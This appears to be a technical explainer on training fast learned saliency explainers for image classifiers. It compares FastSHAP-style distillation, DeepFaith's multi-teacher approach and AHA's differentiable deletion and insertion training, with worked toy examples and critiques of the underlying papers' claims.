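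The explainer was much more accurate than its own labels. Its error matched that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks, depending on the quality of the labels. When trained on 512-mask labels, it matched KernelSHAP with about 20,000 masks, roughly 40 times as many as each label used. Training for fifty passes through the data added computation equivalent to about 183 masks per picture. Labelling all 9,469 training pictures and training the explainer therefore took about as much computation as producing 330 KernelSHAP maps with 20,000 masks each.

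They also compared the two approaches using equal computation. One ran KernelSHAP alone with 2,440 masks per picture, and the other used 2,257 masks per label and the remaining computation to train the explainer. The explainer had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 pictures upwards, and it also did better on pictures it hadn't seen. Labels from permutation sampling, an unbiased method that reveals regions in random orders, gave similar results. FastSHAP's loss, which needs no labels, reached about the same accuracy for the same computation and was slightly better at the largest budget. The main reason to choose regression on labels is therefore convenience, since it also works for attribution methods that have no special loss.

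SGD-Shapley, the third teacher, approximates the solution to KernelSHAP's fitting problem by taking small gradient steps, and earlier work had shown that its estimates are biased. The explainer trained on its labels did worse than the labels on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation and the share of scores with the right sign. A developer who compared only the labels might still have chosen SGD-Shapley, because its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three teachers.

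Covert and colleagues blame the bias, but their bound suggests that bias is only part of the explanation. The labels have an average squared error of $B + N$. An explainer that learned the mean label perfectly would have an error of only $B$, so one with a larger error than its labels must also have failed to learn their mean. The result supports the warning about biased teachers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of bias.

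### Why a good average can hide bad maps

Even with unbiased labels, an explainer can be accurate on average but wrong for many pictures. Covert and colleagues found this with Banzhaf values and LIME, two methods related to the Shapley value. Banzhaf values give every set of visible regions the same weight (in the toy example, each region gets 0.30), and LIME fits an additive approximation with a different weighting. For both methods, most ImageNette maps contained very small scores and a few contained large ones. The explainers had a lower squared error than their training labels but ranked the patches less accurately.

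Suppose the squared scores in each of nine maps sum to 0.01, and those in a tenth sum to 4. An explainer that reproduces the tenth map and outputs zeros for the others has an average squared error of only 0.009 per map. It captures 98% of the total sum of squares but provides no ranking for nine of the ten pictures.

Rescaling every label to the same overall size made the explainer's rankings more accurate than the labels' own (for LIME, at least when the labels were noisier). But it increased the squared error for Banzhaf values, and it biased the labels, because each picture's scale has to be estimated from its noisy label. Shapley values needed no rescaling. Covert and colleagues attribute this partly to the efficiency property, which fixes the sum of the scores and so keeps their scale more consistent between pictures.

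A developer can also look for individual maps that are likely to be wrong. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) did this in *Selective Explanations*, for text and tabular data rather than images. In one of their examples, a language model classified a restaurant review as negative. The explainer failed to mark the words "not amazing" and wrongly marked "Better than". The mean squared error between its explanation and a high-quality one was 0.31, which their correction reduced to 0.07.

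They propose two measures of uncertainty. The first trains several explainers with different random seeds and calculates how much their scores vary for the same input. The second trains another network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate of the Shapley values. The developer then chooses what share of inputs should keep the fast explanation. For the rest, the program computes a new sampled estimate and outputs

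$$\lambda \times \text{explainer's scores} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{sampled estimate}.$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues group inputs by uncertainty and fit a separate $\lambda$ for each group on held-out data.

Averaging an explainer's output with a sampled estimate can be more accurate than using either one alone. Suppose an explainer gives 0.4 to each eye and 0 to each ear in the toy picture, an error of 0.16. A sampled estimate that averages the credits from three random orders also has an expected error of 0.16. Since the sampled estimate is unbiased and independent of the explainer's error, their average has an expected error of $0.25 \times 0.16 + 0.25 \times 0.16 = 0.08$.

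The first measure can't detect a bias that all the explainers share. If all of them learned from the teacher that ignores ears, they would agree perfectly and their uncertainty would be zero. The second measure can reveal this bias, but only if the sampled estimates used for comparison don't share it.

### Accurate values for which question?

The Shapley values depend on $v(S)$, and so on what replaces the hidden regions, although everything so far has treated them as the truth. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for time series, argues that the choice of replacement often dominates the explanation and can obscure the model's actual decisions.

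The objection applies to images even when the computation is exact. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for brown eyes and 0 for blue eyes, and ignores the ears. In half of the training pictures the animal has brown eyes and floppy ears, and in the other half it has blue eyes and upright ears. For an animal with brown eyes and floppy ears, the exact Shapley values are:

| What replaces the hidden regions | Eyes | Ears |
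|---|---|---|
| Nothing: an ideal masked-input model predicts from the visible part | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The same region from a random training picture | 0.50 | 0 |
| A fixed reference image with blue eyes | 1 | 0 |
| A fixed reference image with brown eyes | 0 | 0 |

The first row corresponds to FastSHAP's default. Floppy ears reveal that the eyes are brown, so the masked-input model can predict the output from the ears alone, and the ears receive half the credit. Jethani and colleagues describe this as measuring the model's dependence on the information in each feature, rather than its dependence on the feature in the formula. But a developer who wants to know whether the classifier uses the ears would get the wrong answer, and estimating these values more accurately would not correct it.

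Defenders of the approach might reply that the developer can choose $v(S)$ to fit the question. FastSHAP's loss works with any choice. Jethani and colleagues tried three choices on tabular data from a bank's marketing campaign, and in each case per-input methods needed at least 200 model evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy.

Menadjiev and colleagues generate realistic replacements for the hidden parts of a signal and adapt them to the question. For a heart recording, the replacements can come from healthy patients, to show what is unusual about this patient, or from patients with another diagnosis, to show why the model didn't choose that diagnosis. This resembles the contrastive questions about huskies and shih-tzus, but nobody has tested this version on photographs.

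This reply makes the explanation more precise, but the explanation still depends on the replacements. On synthetic signals, GRAIL's faithfulness score was 0.872 when tested with realistic replacements and −0.184 with unrealistic ones. On heart recordings, the scores were 0.828 and 0.374. Menadjiev and colleagues also used FastSHAP's loss to train a version that is about 1,000 times faster, and report that it is faithful to the kind of replacement it was trained with. A map from such an explainer is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states what replaced the hidden parts.

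### A scientific application

*CASPER* (Rai, Verma and Somya, 2026) shows what can get lost when researchers adopt the method for a practical task. Its classifier detects gravitational waves in spectrograms, images that show a signal's strength by time and frequency. The study used 260 recorded events, and the classifier's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.915 on events it hadn't seen (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). An explainer based on FastSHAP then scores every pixel, and the two networks together take less than 45 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

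However, the training masks show each pixel with probability 0.5 instead of following the Shapley distribution. A spectrogram has 65 × 69 = 4,485 pixels, so almost every mask shows close to half of them, and the explainer never learns what a pixel contributes when nearly everything else is hidden or visible. For a related problem, Covert and colleagues proved that a least-squares fit to such masks gives Banzhaf values. CASPER's loss has additional terms, but the choice of masks gives no reason to expect Shapley values. Rai and colleagues didn't compare the maps with reference values.

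When they tested the ranking, masking the top 1% of pixels lowered the classifier's average confidence by about 0.05, and masking the top 10% lowered it by about 0.19. They report no figures for masking randomly chosen pixels, so it is unclear how much of this drop is due to the ranking. As further support, they point out that the map follows the chirp, the rising track that two merging black holes leave in a spectrogram, but a map that only traced the brightest pixels would probably follow it too.

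## What does an explainer inherit from Grad-CAM and other hand-designed methods?

Schinagl and colleagues warn that explainers may adopt their teachers' biases, a concern that is especially relevant to heuristic teachers such as Grad-CAM. For image classifiers, how much this matters depends on how often developers train explainers on such teachers and which of the teachers' errors the explainers learn.

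### How often image explainers learn from heuristic teachers

As their example, Schinagl and colleagues cite *Learning to Explain: Generating Stable Explanations Fast*, in which Situ, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to reproduce the word scores that six attribution methods gave for text classifiers. There is little comparable work on images, and most of it differs from distillation in some important way.

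*CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains explainers, some of them for image classifiers, to predict how much a model's error grows when one region is hidden. This is a form of occlusion, so the training labels for the four-region classifier would again be zero everywhere.

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, used Grad-CAM maps of sharp photographs as training targets for blurred copies. In one blurred photograph that a classifier labelled "fish", Grad-CAM marked the man in the picture instead. Training penalized the squared difference between the blurred copy's map and the sharp photograph's map, which Zhang and colleagues assumed to be correct. Yet they concede that the map of the man shows what was important to the classifier's decision on the blurred picture, so it is the faithful map in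 the sense used here. Their method retrains the classifier itself rather than training a separate explainer, so the new map may be faithful to the new classifier.

Lee and Kim (2021), in *Explaining Neural Networks Using Attentive Knowledge Distillation*, trained a second network to imitate the classifier rather than its saliency maps, then built saliency maps from that second network. On ImageNet, the second network was 73.7% accurate and the classifier 76.2%, so the two must disagree on some images. For those images, the map explains the second network's prediction instead of the classifier's.

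The clearest example among image explainers is DeepFaith, a 2025 system that learns from 14 methods at once. Most of the other image explainers covered so far train on masking losses or estimates of Shapley values. Heuristic teachers therefore account for a small part of the work on images, but the risk is real for anyone who uses them.

### What distillation did to word scores

The text experiments are still useful because they compare explainers directly with their teachers. Situ and colleagues gave a classifier only the 30% of words that a method ranked highest and recorded how often its prediction matched its prediction for the full text. The table gives the percentage of matches for news articles and film reviews. Deep SHAP is a propagation method that approximates Shapley values.

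| Teacher | News: teacher / explainer | Reviews: teacher / explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 94 / 89 | 88 / 83 |
| Gradients | 89 / 91 | 73 / 66 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 / 90 | 95 / 83 |
| LIME | 100 / 96 | 86 / 81 |
| KernelSHAP | 79 / 89 | 34 / 70 |
| Deep SHAP | 82 / 77 | 68 / 70 |
| Random words | 60 | 37 |

KernelSHAP did slightly worse than randomly chosen words on the reviews, but the explainer trained on its scores reached 70%. KernelSHAP draws random masks, and training an explainer on many documents can average out the resulting noise, as Covert and colleagues found for images. Layer-wise relevance propagation has no sampling noise to remove, and its explainer lost 7 and 12 points. LIME also samples at random, yet its explainer did slightly worse than LIME. LIME's scores already preserved the prediction for every news article, so its explainer could not improve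 on them there. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, every teacher and explainer scored between 63% and 67%, and random words scored 65%, so this task does not show which is better.

Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, trained text explainers on integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. They state that the teacher's faithfulness is an upper bound on the evidence for the explainer's faithfulness. That is right about the evidence, because a good match with the teacher can't show that the explainer is better than the teacher, but the KernelSHAP result shows that the explainer's maps can still be better. Imitation can also introduce new errors. For one positive film review, the explainer gave "tormented" a strongly negative score that integrated gradients had not given it.

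### Why a rule's errors don't average out

Grad-CAM has no sampling noise to average out. Its formula also doesn't estimate any quantity beyond its own output, so Grad-CAM's error is undefined until someone specifies a target to compare the output with.

A small example shows how such an error can arise. Suppose a classifier's last convolutional layer has one feature map with two positions, whose values are $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, and the class score is $3a_1 - a_2 = 1$. The gradients are 3 and −1, which average 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by this average and outputs 1 and 2. It therefore ranks the second position above the first, although the first raises the class score by 3 and the second lowers it by 2.

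An explainer trained on these maps would learn the same mistake, and all of that error would count as bias in Covert and colleagues' bound.

The problem occurs only with some classifiers. ResNet-50 averages each feature map before its final linear layer, so the gradient is the same at every position in a map and averaging it changes nothing. VGG-16 has fully connected layers that can treat positions differently, so Grad-CAM can mark regions that counted against the class.

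### Teachers that hardly depend on the classifier

A worse problem with some hand-designed methods is that their maps barely change when the classifier does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that explains its decision should change.

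Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards every negative signal on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, detailed maps. Those maps barely changed after the upper layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a classifier. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods still produced maps much like those for properly trained networks.

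Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained this result in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the picture. A simplified version of the argument starts with a layer of many filters $w$ whose weights are independent, normally distributed random numbers. For a small patch $x$ of the picture, count only the filters that respond positively. Their average contribution is

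$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot \mathbf{1}\{w^\top x > 0\}\right] = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|x\|},$$

which is the patch itself on a different scale. Guided backpropagation sends only non-negative signals back to these filters, so their contributions add up to something that resembles the patch. An ordinary gradient sends back signals of both signs. In a random network these largely cancel, leaving noise. The clear outlines in a guided-backpropagation map can therefore come from the picture and the method, without any contribution from what the classifier learned.

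In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a related failure in methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. All the methods they tested except DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, produced maps that hardly depended on the later layers.

Their explanation applies to rules that pass back only positive contributions. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to turn all starting scores toward the same direction. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to input 1 and 30% to input 2, while the second passes 40% and 60%. The table shows the relevance scores for two classes, each starting with all its relevance on a different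 output neuron.

| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers it is below 0.00001, so the two classes have practically the same map. In a real network the shares depend on the picture, so different pictures still get different maps, but the map no longer explains why the classifier preferred one class to another.

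In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of task confounds the randomization tests. If an image contains only one prominent object, maps for very different networks may all mark it, and their similarity then reflects the task as much as the method. In their experiments with simple custom tasks, some of the conclusions originally drawn from the tests appeared to be artifacts of the task.

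*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) raised two further objections. Uninformative, noisy maps do very well on the test because noise changes completely from one run to the next. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the activations below them intact. Channels with large activations are therefore still likely to contribute strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Both objections hold, although several of the paper's authors helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods under criticism.

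The tests are therefore a poor way to rank teachers, and passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness. The case against guided backpropagation is stronger because it rests on more than similarity scores. Nie and colleagues derived the reconstruction from the method's rule.

### Which errors an explainer copies

An explainer can learn any part of its teacher's map that is predictable from the image. The outlines in guided-backpropagation maps are easy to predict, since a network can find edges without any information about the classifier. An explainer trained on these maps would copy the outlines, probably before it learned any weaker signal from the classifier's decision. It would also inherit the lack of class differences that Sixt and colleagues described. An explainer trained on Grad-CAM would inherit its coarse grid, which has only 7 × 7 cells for ResNet-50 at the usual input size.

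The fine speckle in plain gradient maps can change sharply after a tiny change to the picture, so an explainer of limited size will tend to output a smoother regional average. This smoothing may make the map easier to read and may bring the ranking of regions closer to their real influence, but no step in the training checks whether the ranking improves.

Smoothing can also remove correct information. A method that measures the classifier's response to each picture can find an unusual cue, such as the black sheep that RISE highlighted for "cow". An explainer trained on thousands of ordinary cows and sheep may output the map that usually fits such scenes. Rare, surprising maps are often the ones a developer most needs, and they are the hardest to learn from limited examples.

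### DeepFaith: fourteen teachers at once

If different teachers make different errors, combining them might cancel some of these errors out. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, tested this idea with image, text and tabular classifiers. The conference version appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*. For DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the procedure has four steps:

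1. Run 14 attribution methods on 20,000 pictures from the validation set, which gives 280,000 maps. The methods include Grad-CAM, two of its variants, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. For each picture, find groups of maps with a cosine similarity above 0.90 and keep only the first map in each group. Without this step, several near-identical methods could outvote the others.
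3. Score the remaining maps on ten measures of faithfulness. On each measure, set a threshold at the lowest 13% of the scores, and discard any map that falls below even one threshold.
4. Train a transformer to imitate the surviving maps, then gradually shift to a second loss that uses the classifier's responses directly.

Four of the ten measures correlate the total score of a set of regions with the drop in the classifier's output when those regions are removed. The other six, including deletion and insertion, remove or restore regions in ranked order. About 25% of the maps would pass all ten thresholds if a map's results on the ten measures were unrelated, and 87% would if the measures agreed perfectly.

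This filter rejects a map for one poor result, even if the map does very well on another measure. On ResNet-50, for example, integrated gradients had the best average deletion score of all the teachers, but the worst average score on the test that removes the least important regions first. The filter is therefore likely to discard many integrated gradients maps.

Guo and colleagues also ran two of the teachers, LIME and KernelSHAP, with only 10 samples per picture, too few for their best results. By comparison, the noisiest KernelSHAP labels that Covert and colleagues used for images had 512. Labelling still took a lot of computing time. At the reported time per map for DeiT, computing all 14 maps for each of 20,000 pictures takes about 24 hours if they run one at a time, before any scoring. Score-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that runs the classifier many times per picture, accounts for about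 85% of this time.

For the training step, let $a_\theta(x)$ be the explainer's map, $s$ a surviving teacher map, $f(x)$ the class probability and $f(x \setminus S)$ the probability without the regions in set $S$. With $\tau$ as a measure of similarity or correlation, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{imitation} = \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[1 - \tau\left(a_\theta(x), s\right)\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{correlation} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\tau\left[\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_\theta(x)_i\right)_{S}, \left(f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\right)_{S}\right].$$

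Training minimizes $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{imitation} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{correlation}$. The weight $\alpha$ starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, so the explainer first learns to produce plausible maps and then adjusts them to the classifier.

Combining teachers under the first loss cancels only the errors on which they disagree. If $\tau$ is cosine similarity, the best map for a picture points in the direction of the average of the surviving maps, after rescaling each to length 1. Suppose one teacher marks only the eyes in the toy picture, with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, and another marks only the ears. Their average gives all four regions equal scores, as the classifier's symmetry requires. But if the second teacher's scores are 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average also ignores the ears. These two maps have a cosine similarity of 0.86, so both survive the removal of duplicates even though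 they share an error.

### What each loss contributed

Guo and colleagues trained the DeiT explainer with both losses and with each one alone. In the table, faithfulness correlation is one of the four correlation measures, and a perfect score is 1. The last column, region perturbation, is the average fall in class probability as regions are removed in order from most to least important, so higher is better.

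| Training loss | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Region perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.127 | 0.568 | 0.026 | 0.486 |
| Imitation only | 0.185 | 0.501 | 0.022 | 0.456 |
| Correlation only | 0.380 | 0.552 | −0.047 | 0.373 |

Using both losses gave the best result in every column. Adding the correlation loss improved on imitation alone, so the final explainer did more than copy its teachers. Without the imitation loss, the explainer had by far the worst deletion score, but its insertion score was better than the imitation-only version's.

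It also did worst on the faithfulness correlation, which is close to what its own loss was meant to maximize. The problem was therefore the optimization, and the experiment doesn't show that the objective itself is bad. Guo and colleagues report that the correlation loss does not converge when used alone. One likely reason is that training computed it from only ten samples per picture. Even for a map unrelated to the classifier, correlations from ten random sets would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.33.

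On the same pictures and with the same settings, deletion (the probability that remains) and region perturbation (the amount lost) should add up to the classifier's average probability for the unaltered pictures, whichever map sets the order, but the sums for the three versions in the table are 0.613, 0.641 and 0.753. Guo and colleagues may have scored the versions on different pictures or with different settings, or the table may contain errors. Both columns rank the versions in the same order, but the size of the gaps is uncertain.

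The comparison with the teachers has the same problem. For ResNet-50, the sum is between 0.741 and 0.744 for all 14 teachers but 0.783 for DeepFaith. For EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier, it is about 0.693 for the teachers and 0.765 for DeepFaith. The next table shows ImageNet results for both classifiers. The average rank is a method's mean rank among 15 methods across all ten measures, where 1 is best.

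| Method | EfficientNet: deletion / insertion / average rank | ResNet-50: deletion / insertion / average rank |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 0.174 / 0.525 / 4.4 | 0.106 / 0.577 / 3.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.138 / 0.506 / 5.0 | 0.096 / 0.450 / 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.103 / 0.397 / 7.0 | 0.078 / 0.368 / 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.099 / 0.404 / 6.6 | 0.088 / 0.367 / 7.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 10 samples | 0.158 / 0.554 / 5.9 | 0.164 / 0.435 / 8.9 |
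| LIME, 10 samples | 0.231 / 0.593 / 6.6 | 0.169 / 0.562 / 8.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.372 / 0.535 / 10.3 | 0.250 / 0.513 / 10.4 |

DeepFaith had the best average rank for both classifiers, but several teachers beat it on individual measures. Seven had better deletion scores for EfficientNet, and five did for ResNet-50. On EfficientNet, KernelSHAP using ten samples beat it on both deletion and insertion. The abstract of the 2026 version describes the explainer as outperforming all earlier methods across all measures, but the 2025 tables support this only for the average rank.

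An average rank favors a method that never does badly, which the filter also selected for. Guo and colleagues used the same ten measures to select the training labels and to evaluate the finished explainer. They tested it on pictures outside the training set, so the result shows that the explainer learned to score well on new pictures. But the result isn't independent evidence that the maps are faithful, because any weakness the measures share would affect both the labels and the evaluation. A fairer test would leave some measures out of the filter and compare methods using only those.

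### Can one map be best on every measure?

Guo and colleagues support the correlation loss with a theorem, according to which a single map can be optimal on all ten measures. This would resolve the conflict between deletion and insertion. The 2025 version begins by supposing that for every picture there is a map $s^*$ with the highest possible correlation for every collection of region sets. The argument for deletion then runs as follows:

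1. Take two sets of regions, $A$ and $B$. With only two sets, the correlation is highest when the set with the larger total score also causes the larger drop. If removing $A$ lowers the output more than removing $B$ does, $s^*$ must therefore give $A$ the larger total.
2. The $k$ regions that $s^*$ ranks highest have the largest total of any $k$ regions, so removing them causes at least as large a drop as removing any other $k$.
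3. Since this is true for every $k$, ranking the regions by $s^*$ gives the best possible deletion score.

Similar reasoning covers the other ranking measures. The steps follow from the assumption, but the assumption fails for the four-region classifier, whose output drops only when both eyes (regions 1 and 2) or both ears (regions 3 and 4) are missing. This counterexample doesn't come from either version of the paper.

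| Regions removed | Drop in output | What $s^*$ must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | $s_1 + s_2 > s_2 + s_4$, so $s_1 > s_4$ |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | $s_3 + s_4 > s_1 + s_3$, so $s_4 > s_1$ |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | |

Region 1 would have to score both higher and lower than region 4, so no such map exists. The theorem's conclusion also fails here, because no ranking of these regions has both the best deletion score and the best insertion score.

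The theorem still fails under a weaker assumption. If we fix one collection, such as all 16 possible sets of the four regions, some map must have the highest correlation with the drops. Here that map gives every region the same score and reaches a correlation of 0.76. But it doesn't rank the regions, and breaking its ties at random gives a worse average deletion score than ranking both eyes first, so the best map for this correlation isn't the best for deletion.

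The original assumption holds if removing each region lowers the output by a fixed amount, regardless of which others are missing, and those amounts are then the ideal scores. Classifiers with redundant or interacting evidence don't work this way, so the theorem relies on a strong assumption about the model. The 2026 abstract nevertheless describes the training objective as free from assumptions about the model or task, and according to the conference slides, Guo and colleagues prove that the optimal map exists.

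The correlation loss doesn't need the theorem to work. A developer can minimize it for any classifier, and in the DeiT experiment it improved on imitation. But when the evidence is redundant, different sets of regions require different scores, so the explainer learns a compromise that depends on which sets the training program samples.

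## Does training directly on the deletion and insertion scores solve the problem?

DeepFaith used faithfulness measures to select its teachers' maps, but a developer can also drop the teachers and train on such measures directly. Schinagl and colleagues did this in April 2026 with Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), an explainer trained to lower the deletion score of its maps and raise their insertion score. This brings the training loss closer to the scores that papers report. Whether the maps also better reflect what the classifier used depends on how well those scores measure faithfulness.

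### Searching for the best order in each picture

An earlier method optimized the same scores without training an explainer. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, asked why researchers judge maps by these metrics but don't use them to make the maps. Their method, MDA, runs a new search for every picture:

1. Start from a blurred copy and repeatedly reveal the patch that raises the class probability most, until the probability reaches 90% of its value for the full picture. On ViT-B/16, this took about 48 of the 196 patches.
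2. Order the remaining patches for deletion by working backwards. Start from a black picture, repeatedly add the patch that leaves the class probability lowest, and reverse the resulting order. Working forwards gives a weaker signal, because removing one patch often changes little while other patches still show the same feature.
3. Give each patch a score that preserves this order and follows the changes in class probability as closely as possible.

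To save time, the search considers only 28 candidate patches at each step. It takes them from the map of an existing attention-based method, so MDA still depends on a hand-designed method.

Walker and colleagues expected the best order for insertion to conflict with the best order for deletion, and their results support this. On 5,000 ImageNet images, MDA had an insertion score of 0.856, compared with 0.761 for Transformer Input Sampling (TIS), the best of seven other methods. But MDA's deletion score of 0.232 was worse than TIS's 0.196 and the scores of three other methods. Walker and colleagues attribute this to MDA's first step, which reserves the top of the ranking for insertion.

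### How AHA makes a ranking trainable

An explainer can't learn from the ordinary deletion and insertion scores by gradient descent because they depend only on the order in which it ranks the regions. A slight change to one region's saliency normally doesn't change the order, so the gradient is zero. When two regions swap places, the scores jump and have no gradient at that point.

AHA replaces the sorted order with a soft one that changes gradually, using a procedure called Gumbel-Sinkhorn. With $N$ regions, rank $j$ has the target value $p_j = (N-j+1)/N$, so three ranks have targets of 1, 0.667 and 0.333. The program compares the attribution $a_i$ of each region with each target:

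$$L_{ij} = -(a_i - p_j)^2, \qquad \tilde{L}_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij} + G_{ij}}{\tau}.$$

$G_{ij}$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, added so that different orders are tried during training, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how soft the result is. The program takes the exponential of every $\tilde{L}_{ij}$ and then, for 30 rounds, divides each row by its sum and then each column by its sum. Every row and column of the resulting matrix $P$ sums to approximately 1, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of region $i$ assigned to rank $j$.

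Suppose the explainer gives regions A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. With a temperature of 0.1 and no noise, the calculation gives:

| Region | Exponentials for ranks 1, 2, 3 | Shares after normalizing | Part selected at steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5) | 0.082, 0.757, 0.757 | 0.187, 0.625, 0.187 | 0.187, 0.813, 1 |
| B (0.9) | 0.905, 0.580, 0.040 | 0.809, 0.187, 0.004 | 0.809, 0.996, 1 |
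| C (0.1) | 0.000, 0.040, 0.580 | 0.004, 0.187, 0.809 | 0.004, 0.191, 1 |

The last column contains the soft masks. At step $k$, a region's mask value is the sum of its shares in the first $k$ ranks, $m_i^{(k)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}$. An ordinary mask would select only B at the first step, then both B and A at the second. The soft mask selects 81% of B and 19% of A at the first step, so for insertion the program fills B with a blend of 81% original picture and 19% reference image, and A with the reverse.

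If A's score rises to 0.6, the order stays the same and so do the ordinary masks. But A's value in the first soft mask rises from 0.19 to 0.25, and B's falls from 0.81 to 0.75. The classifier's output for the blended picture can change too, so training receives a gradient. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_{del}\,\text{deletion}_{soft} - \lambda_{ins}\,\text{insertion}_{soft},$$

where both scores use soft masks and both weights are 1.

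The soft masks depend on how far apart the scores are, not on how close they are to the targets. Expanding the square gives $-a_i^2 + 2a_ip_j - p_j^2$. The first term depends only on the region and the last only on the rank, so the normalization cancels both and leaves $2a_ip_j/\tau$. At a temperature of 1, the value that Schinagl and colleagues used, scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 would give a much vaguer first mask of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25, but scores of 5, 9 and 1 would give exactly the masks in the table. The explainer can therefore sharpen its masks by spreading its scores further apart. This may partly explain why the temperature hardly mattered. Insertion minus deletion varied only from 0.703 to 0.715 for temperatures between 0.5 and 2.

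### Regions, sampled steps and refinement

Sorting all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image would require a matrix with 2.5 billion entries and would let the explainer exploit fine patterns to which the classifier is vulnerable. During training, AHA therefore averages its map over the cells of a grid, sorts the cells and enlarges the masks to the size of the image. It draws a new grid size, between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 cells, and a random offset each time so that the explainer doesn't adapt to one layout. It evaluates only 16 evenly spaced steps of each curve. A small additional loss penalizes isolated peaks by comparing the map with a smoothed copy of itself.

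The explainer scores every pixel, although training never ranks anything smaller than an 8 × 8 block. The shifting grids constrain finer detail only indirectly. Much of that detail probably comes from DINOv3, the large pretrained network that produces the explainer's own image features. Schinagl and colleagues keep DINOv3 frozen and train only a decoder on top of it and a learned code for each class.

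A user can refine a map by training the decoder for a few more steps on the test picture, with the same loss but without the noise. This requires gradients through the classifier, so refinement gives up two advantages of a learned explainer, which otherwise needs only one forward pass and no access to the classifier's internals.

### Results on ImageNet

Schinagl and colleagues evaluated AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, averaging over black, grey and blurred reference images. The table shows results for ViT-B/16's predicted class. The last two measures compare the classifier's confidence before and after multiplying the picture by the map. Average drop is the percentage by which confidence falls, and "confidence raised" is the percentage of pictures for which it rises.

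| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Confidence raised | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 | 4.4 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9 | 33.4 | 0.251 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.3 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 45.6 | 1.167 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 36.8 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 42.3 | 0.547 |

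In a single pass, AHA slightly beat TIS on deletion but lost by more on insertion, so TIS had the better insertion-minus-deletion score (0.496 against 0.473). But AHA was about 70 times as fast. With three refinement steps, AHA beat TIS on both scores in about half the time. On ViT-B/32, a version with larger patches, AHA with refinement clearly beat TIS on deletion (0.126 against 0.170), but TIS was still marginally ahead on insertion (0.609 against 0.608).

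TIS does better on both average drop and confidence raised, but these metrics are weak evidence. A map with the maximum value everywhere except in one corner pixel barely changes the picture. Its average drop is close to zero, and it will probably raise the confidence for about half of the pictures, a larger share than any method in the table achieves. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map, can outperform leading methods on existing metrics.

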